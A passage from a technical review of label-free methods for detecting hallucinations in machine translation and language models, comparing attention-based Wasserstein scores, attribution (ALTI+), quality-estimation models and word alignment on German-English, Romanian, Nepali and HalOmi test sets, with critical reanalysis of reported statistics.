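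The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested an automatic response on 200 translations flagged for their low probability. They generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the model, then used a quality estimation model to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, the hallucination rate fell to a third of its original level, and almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. A false alarm in such a system mostly wastes computing time. At a 1% false positive rate, generating ten alternatives per alarm would add about 11% to the number of translations generated. At 47.56%, the system would generate almost six times as many translations as before.

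### Where labels still enter

Guerreiro and colleagues call their detector fully unsupervised, and it needs no training on labelled hallucinations, but human judgements still influence it in several places. The COMET model used for filtering was trained on human ratings, though the filter makes little difference. The researchers also chose the percentile range for Wass-Combo, from the 98th to the 100th, to match published hallucination rates, which had to be estimated by other means.

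The hyperparameters are a more serious concern. Guerreiro and colleagues compared settings on the same 3,415 annotated translations as in their main results, and describe no separate validation set. This probably made little difference for Wass-to-Data, since a wider length window and a larger sample of references both did slightly better than the reported settings. For Wass-Combo, the reported 99.9th percentile was the best of the four on both measures. Choosing it gave the method a modest advantage, since the 99th percentile would have given an AUROC 1.4 points lower.

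Conformal methods can depend on labels in a way that is easy to overlook, through the choice of reference sample. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) calibrates only on questions the model answers reliably, which it identifies by comparing the model's answers with reference answers.

Using labels to choose the threshold can make a weak detector look better than it is. Onyshchuk and colleagues list their attention detector's supervision as "None", but they chose its threshold by trying different values on the evaluation data. They tested the detector on summaries of news articles, using the language model T5-base. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful summaries passed, so guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 57.2% on the CNN/DailyMail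 dataset and 57.6% on XSum.

The CNN/DailyMail test has 558 summaries, of which about 57 are unfaithful. With so few, picking the best of all possible thresholds would raise even a meaningless score to about 54% on average, according to the large-sample formula for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. It would reach 57.2% about one time in nine. If the researchers also used the labels to decide whether high or low scores were suspicious, the average would be about 56%, and a meaningless score would reach 57.2% more than one time in five. The 57.2% result on CNN/DailyMail is therefore weak evidence that the detector works at all. A classifier that Onyshchuk and colleagues trained with labels on attention features from CNN/DailyMail scored only 44.2% on XSum.

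## Detection results for German, Romanian and Nepali translations

Most of the evidence for the three attention scores comes from the 3,415 German-English translations that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins collected. A small Transformer with about 77 million parameters produced them. The researchers trained it on two-thirds of a public corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and took the test sentences from the remaining third. The set includes 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory hallucinations, along with 1,073 translations with lesser errors, so a good detector has to rank hallucinations above both correct translations and ordinary bad ones.

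### How far to trust the test set

Two professional translators labelled the same random sample of 400 translations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. Some of the detectors' difficulty with strongly detached hallucinations may therefore come from inconsistent labels.

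The 118 fully detached hallucinations contain only 44 different English outputs. The model produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful" both for a sentence about opening the windows of a hotel room and for one about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry. Only four of the 44 are exact copies of training translations, though many contain long phrases that are frequent in the training data. Results for this type therefore depend a lot on how one model behaves when it falls back on a few stock sentences.

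Comparisons between detectors are complicated because two of them, the model's own probability and Attn-ign-SRC (which counts ignored source words), were used to help select the translations. The set therefore includes many of their false alarms, which makes them look worse, but also the hallucinations they ranked highest, which makes them look better. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The errors in this set are also typical of an older kind of translation system. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) report that additions by large language models at a commercial translation company are often fluent and on topic, and sometimes only a word or two long. In one Dutch translation, the model replaced "its" in "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" with "North Korea's", although the source sentence named no country. None of the three hallucination types in the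 German-English set covers an addition that small.

### Overall results

Guerreiro and colleagues compared their three scores with Attn-ign-SRC and sequence log-probability, two older detectors that also need only the translation model. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its translation, and low values count as suspicious.

They also tested two external models, CometKiwi and LaBSE. CometKiwi estimates translation quality without a human reference translation. It has 565 million parameters, about seven times as many as the translation model, and its developers trained it on more than a million human ratings. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into vectors, and the detector uses the similarity between the source and translation vectors. Its developers trained it on billions of sentences to pick a sentence's true translation from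 several alternatives, a task similar to spotting detached translations.

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR@90TPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 80.37 | 72.22 |
| Wass-to-Data | 84.20 | 48.15 |
| Wass-Combo | 87.17 | 47.56 |
| Attn-ign-SRC | 79.36 | 72.83 |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.40 | 59.02 |
| CometKiwi | 86.96 | 53.61 (probably 35.15) |
| LaBSE | 91.72 | 26.91 |

Wass-Combo is the best of the detectors that need only the translation model. Its AUROC is almost 4 points higher than that of sequence log-probability and its false positive rate is 11 points lower, though still very high.

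Guerreiro and colleagues are probably wrong to conclude that Wass-Combo has far fewer false alarms than CometKiwi. They report that a CometKiwi threshold that catches 90% of strongly detached hallucinations, the hardest type for it to detect, wrongly flags 42.98% of other translations. The same threshold catches more than 90% of the other two types, so the rate for all hallucinations together can't be higher than about 43%, and the reported 53.61% is impossible. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, which shares two authors with the original paper, reports the same AUROC for CometKiwi on the same translations but a false positive rate of 35.15%. At that rate, CometKiwi has considerably fewer false alarms than Wass-Combo.

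The two are tied on AUROC, since the 0.2-point gap between them is well within sampling error. Guerreiro and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.07 points for Wass-Combo, but this only covers the random choice of references. The choice of hallucinations adds much more uncertainty. With 294 of them, the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC gives about 1.3 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because so many of the fully detached examples repeat the same output.

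CometKiwi's performance may be largely due to its training data, which included hallucinations. An earlier version, COMET-QE, had an AUROC of only 70.15 on the same translations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest, based on this improvement, that quality models need more bad translations in their training data.

The attention score can still improve detection when an external model is available. The aggregation study rescaled several detectors' scores to a common range and combined them. Combining LaBSE with CometKiwi gave an AUROC of 93.32 and a false positive rate of 20.67%. Adding Wass-Combo improved these to 94.11 and 17.27%. This was the best combination of three detectors, but identifying it required labels. Without any external model, combining Wass-Combo with sequence log-probability and an attribution method gave an AUROC of 89.07 and a false positive rate of 42.50%.

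### Results by type of hallucination

Results differ widely between types, which the overall figures don't show. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC followed by the false positive rate at 90% recall, both as percentages.

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 96.35 / 3.27 | 72.19 / 88.32 | 69.75 / 78.78 |
| Wass-to-Data | 88.24 / 36.60 | 77.60 / 63.96 | 87.80 / 40.04 |
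| Wass-Combo | 96.57 / 3.56 | 78.89 / 64.55 | 85.74 / 41.38 |
| Attn-ign-SRC | 95.76 / 8.51 | 77.42 / 76.68 | 59.53 / 81.24 |
| Sequence log-probability | 95.64 / 4.62 | 80.15 / 65.39 | 71.10 / 72.99 |
| CometKiwi | 87.75 / 33.70 | 81.78 / 42.98 | 93.04 / 23.80 |
| LaBSE | 98.91 / 0.52 | 89.72 / 28.88 | 84.62 / 50.26 |

Most detectors easily catch fully detached hallucinations. Wass-to-Unif does well on them because a decoder that keeps attending to the same few source tokens still has concentrated attention after pooling. Attn-ign-SRC has almost the same AUROC as Wass-to-Unif.

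Wass-to-Data is 8 points behind on this type, and Guerreiro and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that it measures how many token positions attention has to move. If a source has nine tokens and the references spread their attention evenly over them, a decoder that attends only to the last token is 4 positions away on average, but one that attends only to the middle token is 2.2 away. Wass-to-Unif gives both the same score of 0.89. These distances also tend to be larger for long sources, so a good translation of a long sentence can score higher than a hallucination from a short one. Counting every move equally in Wass-to-Data, whatever its length, would test this explanation, but Guerreiro and colleagues published that result only for all types together.

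The order reverses for oscillatory hallucinations, with Wass-to-Data 18 points ahead of Wass-to-Unif. A decoder that repeats itself may still attend to several relevant source words, so its attention needn't be very concentrated. Wass-to-Data can detect attention that is unusual in other ways. It also benefits from the length filter, which penalises overlong translations.

Sequence log-probability detects oscillation poorly, probably because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more predictable, so the model assigns high probability to a bad translation. LaBSE also does less well on oscillation, perhaps because repeating a phrase doesn't change the meaning of a sentence enough to move its vector far from the source's.

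Strongly detached hallucinations are the hardest type for Wass-Combo. Some score as high as fully detached ones, while others look like ordinary translations. To catch 90% of them, Wass-to-Unif wrongly flags 88% of other translations, only slightly fewer than the 90% that random flagging would. Sequence log-probability has the highest AUROC of the detectors that need no external model, but with 90 examples, its 1.3-point lead over Wass-Combo is well within the margin of error.

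For every type, at least one external model beats all three attention scores. The attention scores, however, take little compute and need no second model.

### Romanian and Nepali

No comparable set of annotated hallucinations existed for other language pairs at the time, so Guerreiro and colleagues inferred labels from quality ratings. They used 7,000 Romanian-English and 7,000 Nepali-English translations, each rated from 1 to 100 by three people. They counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two raters gave it a 1, which produced 237 hallucinations for Romanian and 30 for Nepali. Other rules, such as requiring an average rating below 5, led to similar results.

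A rating of 1 indicates an extremely bad translation, which isn't quite the same as a hallucination. The rule also leaves out milder hallucinations, which probably makes the test easier than the German one. But the two sets are useful because their hallucinations differ so much. Almost all the Romanian ones are fully detached, and almost all the Nepali ones are oscillatory.

| Detector | AUROC, Romanian (%) | AUROC, Nepali (%) | FPR@90TPR, Romanian (%) | FPR@90TPR, Nepali (%) |
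|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 99.30 | 81.49 | 0.46 | 64.23 |
| Wass-to-Data | 96.54 | 90.18 | 10.36 | 48.52 |
| Wass-Combo | 98.75 | 90.16 | 0.46 | 48.52 |
| Attn-ign-SRC | 99.16 | 28.66 | 0.93 | 100.0 |
| Sequence log-probability | 91.97 | 26.38 | 16.42 | 99.94 |
| CometKiwi | 99.62 | 97.64 | 0.49 | 4.03 |
| LaBSE | 99.72 | 92.34 | 0.49 | 20.03 |

CometKiwi's figures aren't a fair test, because its training data included these translations.

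Wass-to-Unif and Wass-to-Data rank in the same order as they did for the corresponding hallucination types in German. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one translation model. It also supports combining the scores, since someone without labels wouldn't know which type a model tends to produce. Wass-Combo's AUROC is within 0.6 points of the better score in both Romanian and Nepali.

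Wass-Combo is far more useful on the Romanian set than on the Nepali set. At 90% recall, it would catch about 214 hallucinations in the Romanian set and raise about 31 false alarms. In the Nepali set, it would catch 27 and raise about 3,400. The Nepali figures are also uncertain because the set contains only 30 hallucinations. The standard error of Wass-to-Data's AUROC is nearly 4 points, and the score of a single hallucination determines the false positive rate at 90% recall.

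Both older detectors do very badly on Nepali. An AUROC of 28.66 means that Attn-ign-SRC ranks a random hallucination as less suspicious than a random other translation about 71% of the time. To catch 27 of the 30 hallucinations, a user would also have to flag all the translations that aren't hallucinations. Small samples can't explain results this far below 50%. Something about these hallucinations causes both detectors to score them as unusually good translations.

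Output length probably explains the result for Attn-ign-SRC. A loop makes the translation longer, which raises the total attention on more source tokens above the cut-off of 0.2, so fewer of them count as ignored. Wass-to-Unif divides by the output length, and its AUROC is 81.49. The gap on oscillation is smaller for German, where Attn-ign-SRC scores 59.53 and Wass-to-Unif scores 69.75.

Sequence log-probability probably fails because loops are predictable. The effect would be stronger in Nepali if the model assigned low probability to its ordinary translations, as one would expect with little training data. Loops would then be among its most probable outputs.

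Reversing the two detectors' scores would raise their AUROCs on Nepali to about 71 and 74 but make them very inaccurate on Romanian. An anomaly score that flags deviations in only one direction can therefore fail completely when the type of hallucination changes, and nobody would notice the failure without labels.

### Attention across all six layers

The original tests used only the last decoder layer. In June 2026, Onyshchuk and colleagues published an analysis of all six layers of the same German-English model. They computed a positional distance from uniform attention at each output step and averaged it over steps. They also computed a distance from the attention of correct translations and introduced a score called routing consistency.

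Routing consistency measures whether the decoder keeps returning to the same source token. At each step and in each layer, find the source token with the most attention. If $p_{\ell j}$ is the share of steps at which token *j* comes first in layer ℓ, and there are *L* layers, the score is

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j} p_{\ell j}\log p_{\ell j}$$

The score is the average entropy with its sign reversed, and a higher score is more suspicious. If the same token gets the most attention at all ten steps of a translation, the score is 0, the highest possible value. If five tokens each get the most attention at two steps, the score is −log 5, or −1.61. The score depends only on which token gets the most attention at each step, not on how much it gets.

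The table gives the AUROC for each type, with 0.5 as chance.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform, best layer | 0.946 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| Distance from uniform, last layer | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Distance from uniform, all layers | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Routing consistency, last layer | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.414 |
| Routing consistency, all layers | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
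| Distance from correct translations, all layers | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |

For fully detached hallucinations, distance from uniform scores 0.584 in the first layer, little better than chance. It scores above 0.93 in layers two through five, peaking in the third, and drops in the sixth. Finding the best layer requires labels, but averaging all six scores only 0.009 lower than the best layer, so a user without labels can use the average.

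Routing consistency is the strongest single score in this analysis for detecting full detachment. It performs at chance on repetitive hallucinations, which suggests that a decoder in a loop moves among source tokens about as much as one producing a good translation. The score also depends on output length. A three-token translation can't score below −log 3, or −1.10, even if a different source token ranks first at every step. Correct short translations will therefore look more suspicious than correct long ones. The researchers don't correct for this.

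Onyshchuk and colleagues also tracked attention over the course of a translation. On average, the decoder's attention shifts quickly between source positions for about the first quarter of the output, with relatively low concentration. It then moves less and becomes more concentrated. In hallucinations, attention is concentrated and nearly fixed from the first step.

If this pattern is reliable, a detector could flag a hallucination after a few tokens and stop the model before it finishes, whereas the original scores require the whole translation. But the evidence is average curves, and the researchers don't report how well the first few steps alone separate hallucinations from other translations. The curves also combine all the hallucination types. Since repetitive hallucinations look normal on routing consistency, the fully detached ones may account for most of the pattern.

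### What the layer results imply

In the last layer, distance from uniform detects strongly detached and repetitive hallucinations worse than chance. Onyshchuk and colleagues say that attention is always most concentrated in this layer, whatever the quality of the translation, so the layer provides no signal for these types. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.374 means that attention tends to be less concentrated for hallucinations than for other translations. A more plausible explanation is that the decoder attends sharply to one source word after another when it translates well, and less sharply when it is only partly using the source.

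The original study used this same layer and got much better results:

| Distance from uniform in the last layer | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory or repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues, attention averaged over steps first | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Onyshchuk and colleagues, distance measured at each step | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |

Some of the gap could come from the labels. Onyshchuk and colleagues count 129 fully detached, 164 strongly detached and 87 repetitive hallucinations, and a translation can belong to more than one group. Vasileva and Sim took 380 hallucinations from the same data, which is the sum of these three numbers, so they probably counted some translations twice. After removing duplicates, Onyshchuk and colleagues have 324 hallucinations, 30 more than the original total. They compare these with 2,882 translations that they call "confirmed-correct",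 but the original annotators judged only 2,048 translations correct, so at least 834 of the comparison translations must contain other errors.

The labels can't explain most of the gap for full detachment, though. If the 129 examples include the original 118, and the 11 new ones all score below every other translation, the original AUROC of 0.964 would fall to about 0.88, still far above 0.750. The rest of the difference must come from how the two studies measure distance, either because one averages the attention first or because they penalize moving it differently.

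Other results from the reanalysis also suggest that the last layer isn't the problem. Routing consistency reaches 0.881 on full detachment in that layer, while distance from uniform reaches 0.750 using the same attention weights. Distance from correct translations, which uses attention averaged over steps, stays at about 0.72 for strongly detached hallucinations in the last layer and between 0.79 and 0.81 for repetitive ones in every layer.

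The finding that detection works best in the second to fifth layers therefore applies to distances measured step by step, and gives users of the original Wass-to-Unif no reason to abandon the last layer. It also does not show that routing consistency is an improvement, since routing consistency scored 0.957 on full detachment, about the same as the 0.964 the original score achieved from a single layer. Neither study computed the original pooled score in all six layers and tested it with the original labels, which would be needed to find the best layer for the original method.

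## Near-chance results across eighteen translation directions

Guerreiro and colleagues tested their scores on base-size Transformers and left larger models to future work. In 2023, Dale and colleagues tried the same scores on a version of NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, about eight times as many as the German-English model. Wass-Combo's AUROC was 0.87 on the German-English translations but averaged 0.53 across 18 translation directions, barely above chance.

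### The HalOmi benchmark

HalOmi pairs English with five languages for which NLLB-200 had plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three for which it had little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The model translated each pair in both directions, and also translated between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair it was not trained on. The source sentences came from a clean multilingual test collection and, for most directions, from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, whose noisier text is more likely to cause hallucinations.

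Professional translators annotated 2,865 translations, between 144 and 197 per direction. One translator labelled each language and another reviewed the labels. They marked hallucinations and omissions (source content missing from the translation). Each is "word-level" if it covers one or two words, "partial" if it covers at least three, and "full" if it covers everything except perhaps a word or two. For example, NLLB-200 translated the German fragment "Selbstangabe) nur geprüfte Dokumente" (roughly, "self-declaration) only checked documents") as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying", which is a full hallucination.

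Ordinary AUROC handles only two classes, so Dale and colleagues extended it to several levels of severity. They compute the share of differently labelled pairs in which the translation with the more severe label has the higher score. Suppose a full hallucination scores 0.6, a partial one 0.8, and two sound translations 0.7 and 0.5. Five pairs have different labels. The full hallucination wrongly scores below the partial one and below the sound translation at 0.7, so the result is 3/5, or 0.6. Ordinary AUROC would ignore the order of the two hallucinations and give 3/4. Random scoring averages 0.5 on both measures.

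### How the attention scores performed

Dale and colleagues computed each score with and without the end-of-sentence token, NLLB-200's main attention sink. They tested omissions only on translations without hallucinations. The table shows averages over the 18 directions:

| Score | Hallucinations | Hallucinations, token removed | Omissions | Omissions, token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
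| Wass-to-Data | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Weighted average of Wass-to-Unif and Wass-to-Data | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

No version detects hallucinations much better than chance. Sequence log-probability, which also needs only the translation model, averaged 0.79, and Dale and colleagues call it the most robust detector across directions. BLASER-QE, an external model trained on human judgements of translations, did about as well in high-resource directions and better in low-resource ones. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* later used BLASER-QE for its automatic labels. Large language models have since outperformed BLASER-QE on HalOmi's high-resource directions, according to research cited by Vasileva and Sim.

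*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the results for each direction. Wass-Combo's scores range from 0.36 for English-to-Arabic to 0.65 for German-to-English and two low-resource directions. These individual scores are unreliable because some directions may contain as few as four or five hallucinations, and with so few, a random score would have a standard error of about 0.14. The average over all 18 directions has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so the average is consistent with chance but not with anything close to 0.87.

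Omission detection is more consistent, with Wass-Combo above 0.5 in every direction, from 0.55 to 0.89.

### Attention compared with attribution

Dale and colleagues connect the failure to the difference between attention and attribution. The attention scores are meant to detect when a translation is detached from its source, but an attention weight doesn't measure how much a source token influenced the output.

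ALTI+, an attribution method from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimates that influence. At each output step, the cross-attention block adds vectors from the source positions to the decoder's own state and normalises the result. Apart from a constant term, the block's output *y* is a sum of separate parts: a vector $T_j$ for each source position and one for the decoder's state. ALTI+ gives each part a contribution based on how close it is to the whole:

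$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the source consists of "Haus" and an end-of-sentence token, and the output vector is (2.0, 3.0):

| Part | Attention weight | Vector added | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Haus" | 0.20 | (1.0, 0) | 20% |
| End of sentence | 0.80 | (0, 0.1) | 2% |
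| Decoder's own state | – | (1.0, 2.9) | 78% |

The output's entries add up to 5. The "Haus" vector is at a distance of 4 from the output, so "Haus" contributes the remaining 1, or 20% of the total. The end-of-sentence token receives four times as much attention as "Haus" but contributes a tenth as much, because its value vector is tiny. The source as a whole contributes 22%.

ALTI+ then multiplies the contribution matrices of successive layers to trace influence back to the original tokens, because the encoder mixes information between positions. In the German-English model studied in the ALTI+ paper, only 41% of the vector at a given position after the last encoder layer came from the token at that position, so attention to a position is only partly attention to the word there. To detect hallucinations, ALTI+ averages the total source contribution over the output tokens and treats low values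 as suspicious. It is also an approximation, because it leaves out the final step that turns vectors into word probabilities.

Attribution didn't do better overall on the German-English translations, where Guerreiro and colleagues compared the two:

| Detector | All hallucinations, AUROC (%) | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | FPR@90TPR, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 84.27 | 98.21 | 73.77 | 71.39 | 66.30 |
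| Wass-Combo | 87.17 | 96.57 | 78.89 | 85.74 | 47.56 |

ALTI+ works best when the whole translation is detached from the source. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) found that at the threshold that caught 90% of fully detached hallucinations, 67% of its alarms were correct, compared with 31% for sequence log-probability. They suggest that averaging over output tokens suits translations that are hallucinated throughout.

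The distinction between attention and attribution is only part of the explanation. Attention can probably stand in for influence in some models, since Wass-Combo did not fail on the German-English translations. In the German-English model used to develop ALTI+, heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token suggests that the decoder is relying on its own state. In NLLB-200, that token receives most of the attention even in good translations, so heavy attention to it is weaker evidence.

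HalOmi also includes an experiment that separates influence from attention. Dale and colleagues created artificial hallucinations by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3. This weakens the source's influence after the model has computed the attention weights, so the weights change only indirectly, through later layers and later words. At ranking hallucinations among the resulting translations, ALTI+ scored 0.83 and Wass-Combo scored 0.61.

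### Why omissions are easier to detect

ALTI+ can also measure how much each source token contributed to the translation, rather than how much the source contributed to each output token. Comparing the two versions helps to explain the uneven results for attention:

| Score | What it measures | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | Total influence of the source | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTI+, reversed | Use of each source token | 0.58 | 0.77 |
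| Wass-to-Data | Distribution of attention over source tokens | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Wass-to-Data performs much like the reversed version. Because attention weights always sum to 1, they can show when the decoder neglects part of the source, as it typically does in an omission, but not when it neglects the whole source, as it does in a full hallucination. The German-English model's hallucinations were detectable because its decoder also kept its attention on a few tokens, but a different model may not do this.

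### Whether attention explains anything

Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that the weights need not correlate strongly with gradient-based importance measures, which estimate how much a small change to each input would alter the output. They also found that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that Jain and Wallace tested simple recurrent models.

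Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment separated the weights from the parameters that normally compute them, so the alternative weights might never occur in a trained model. They also argued that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reviews later work on both sides, including a test in which Serrano and Smith removed input words to see how soon a model changed its decision. Combining attention with gradients identified the important words better than attention alone.

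A hallucination detector can work even if attention doesn't explain the output, as long as the weights differ between hallucinations and other translations. It also uses only weights that the model actually produces. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are therefore weak evidence against it. The loose relationship between weights and influence is a bigger problem, because calibrating a detector on ordinary outputs can't show whether that relationship holds in a new model.

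### Testing the rival explanations

Other differences between the two test sets could also have lowered Wass-Combo's score. One check is whether other detectors suffered too:

| Detector | German-English data | HalOmi, high-resource | HalOmi, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| ALTI+ | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

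HalOmi's measure takes severity into account, so it isn't identical to the one used on the German-English data. But a generally harder test can't explain why Wass-Combo's score falls by 34 points between the German-English data and HalOmi's high-resource directions, because the other three detectors' scores change by at most 6.

Good reference translations are scarce for low-resource languages, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the near-chance results. Wass-Combo did no better in high-resource directions, and Wass-to-Unif, which needs no references, scored 0.49. The quality of the references could still have held back Wass-to-Data. The references' source sentences came from NLLB-200's own training data, whereas the original study used unseen texts, and attention may differ between the two.

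The ban on repeating any sequence of four tokens removes many oscillatory hallucinations, the type on which Wass-to-Data had the clearest advantage. But leaving them out of the German-English results would slightly raise Wass-Combo's score, to about 0.89. The ban probably mattered less in low-resource directions, since *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that another family of multilingual models produced fewer oscillatory and more detached hallucinations there.

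In HalOmi, a single unsupported word counts as a hallucination, and averaging attention over a whole translation dilutes small errors. This probably explains some of the drop, but it can't explain most of it, because ALTI+ also averages over the translation and still scored 0.78 in high-resource directions. Wass-to-Unif also had almost no rank correlation with severity, so it wasn't simply detecting full hallucinations and missing small ones. Separate results for full hallucinations would be a better test, but Dale and colleagues don't report them.

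About a quarter of the HalOmi translations (747) are a uniform random sample. Dale and colleagues chose the rest using eight metrics, none of which measures unusual attention weights. The German-English set includes translations chosen using attention rules. Hallucinations that only attention reveals were therefore more likely to enter that set, which may have inflated attention's results there and lowered them on HalOmi. But detectors that weren't used in the selection can still do well, since BLASER-QE was one of them and had the best average. Results on the random quarter alone would be fairer, though it may contain few hallucinations.

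Removing the end-of-sentence token raised Wass-to-Unif's score from 0.43 to 0.65 on omissions but only from 0.49 to 0.55 on hallucinations. This attention sink was hiding useful information about omissions, but apparently little about hallucinations. The removal was incomplete, though. Mutisya and Mugane's figures for four African languages imply that between a quarter and just over a third of the remaining attention weight would still fall on language tags and punctuation. Those figures average over all layers, while Dale and colleagues used only the last of the decoder's twelve. Hallucinations might be easier to detect in another layer.

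Many of NLLB-200's errors occur on very short or broken inputs. For example, the model translated a colon followed by "Oh" into Spanish as "¿Por qué no lo haces?" ("Why don't you do it?"). Wass-to-Unif and Wass-to-Data both tend to be lower for short sources. If hallucinations come disproportionately from short inputs, both scores will tend to rank them too low, even when their attention is unusual. Dale and colleagues didn't test this, but comparing only translations with similar source lengths would.

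The evidence rules out scarce references and the ban on loops as the main cause of the near-chance results. It does not show how much is due to NLLB-200's use of attention and how much to the inputs on which it hallucinates. HalOmi contains translations from only one model, so separating these two factors would require annotated translations of the same sentences by another model.

### A re-test with somewhat better results

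*Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* tested the detectors again on the ten high-resource directions, labelling each translation as hallucinated or not. Wass-Combo had an AUROC of 64.82, compared with 82.26 for ALTI+ and 86.72 for sequence log-probability. At the threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations, Wass-Combo wrongly flagged 85% of the other translations, compared with 29% for sequence log-probability.

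Wass-Combo may have done better in the aggregation study than in the original test because the data differed. The aggregation study reports more than 3,000 translations, but HalOmi has only 1,537 natural ones in these directions. Doubling that number gives 3,074, so the study may have included the artificial hallucinations, which Wass-Combo detects somewhat better. Even then, Wass-Combo added little to other detectors. The best combination of three included it, but its AUROC was only 0.2 points higher than the best pair's.

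### Optimal transport between words

Optimal transport can work well on HalOmi when it compares words instead of attention weights. Huang and colleagues' method, OTTAWA, uses it to match each word of a translation to words in the source. OTTAWA penalises each match by the distance in meaning between the two words, computed from their LaBSE vectors.

Standard optimal transport has to match every word, so it might pair a hallucinated "dog" with "cat" if the source has no better match. OTTAWA adds a null word to the source, and any number of unsupported words can match it. Its distance from every translated word is normally the median of all the distances between source and translated words. Suppose the four words of a translation are at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 from their best available matches, and the null word is at 0.5. The last word is closer to the null word, so a quarter of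 the translation's mass goes there. The hallucination score combines this mass with a measure of how many words remain unaligned. Swapping source and translation gives a separate score for omissions.

OTTAWA averaged 0.79 for both hallucinations and omissions, while an aligner based on standard optimal transport scored 0.72 for hallucinations and 0.79 for omissions. Much of OTTAWA's performance comes from LaBSE, whose sentence similarity alone scores 0.78 for hallucinations and 0.72 for omissions. OTTAWA also inherits LaBSE's weakness in low-resource languages, where its hallucination score falls from 0.91 to 0.67.

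Word alignment needs only the source and the translation, so it also works for decoder-only language models. Vasileva and Sim, inspired partly by the original attention detector, used alignments in place of attention weights in a commercial translation system. Their detector flags any run of at least two or three words without a counterpart in the source. It can't catch one-word additions, but flagging every unaligned word would have caused too many false alarms.

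## Label-free attention detectors for large language models

Several detectors for large language models compute a score from attention without training a classifier. Their papers call them unsupervised or training-free, although some need labelled answers before use. For translation, Wass-to-Data stores attention from a model's good outputs and measures how far new attention is from it. The detectors discussed here all define normal in other ways. Most of the tests below compare the model's answer with a known correct one, so "hallucination" in this section usually means a wrong answer.

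### LLM-Check and self-attention

LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024, scores how much each token attends to itself. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) gives the formula for a layer with *n* heads and a sequence of *m* tokens:

$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A^{i}_{jj}$$

Here $A^i_{jj}$ is the weight that token *j* puts on itself in head *i*. Each head's attention map is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, and the sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the determinant. Suppose a three-token sequence has the attention rows (1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The determinant is 1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, its logarithm is −2.53, and the score is a third of that, −0.84.

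Dividing by *m* doesn't remove the effect of length. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the score would be −1.51 for 10 tokens and −3.64 for 100. LLM-Check averages over the prompt as well as the answer, so a long document in the prompt tends to lower the score regardless of the answer.

The formula involves no reference distribution, so a user has to know whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, and later papers disagree about this. According to *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, hallucinations have higher scores. Binkowski and colleagues report that LLM-Check's developers observed lower scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also treats weak self-attention as a sign of hallucination, and chooses the layer and threshold on a validation set, which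 requires labels.

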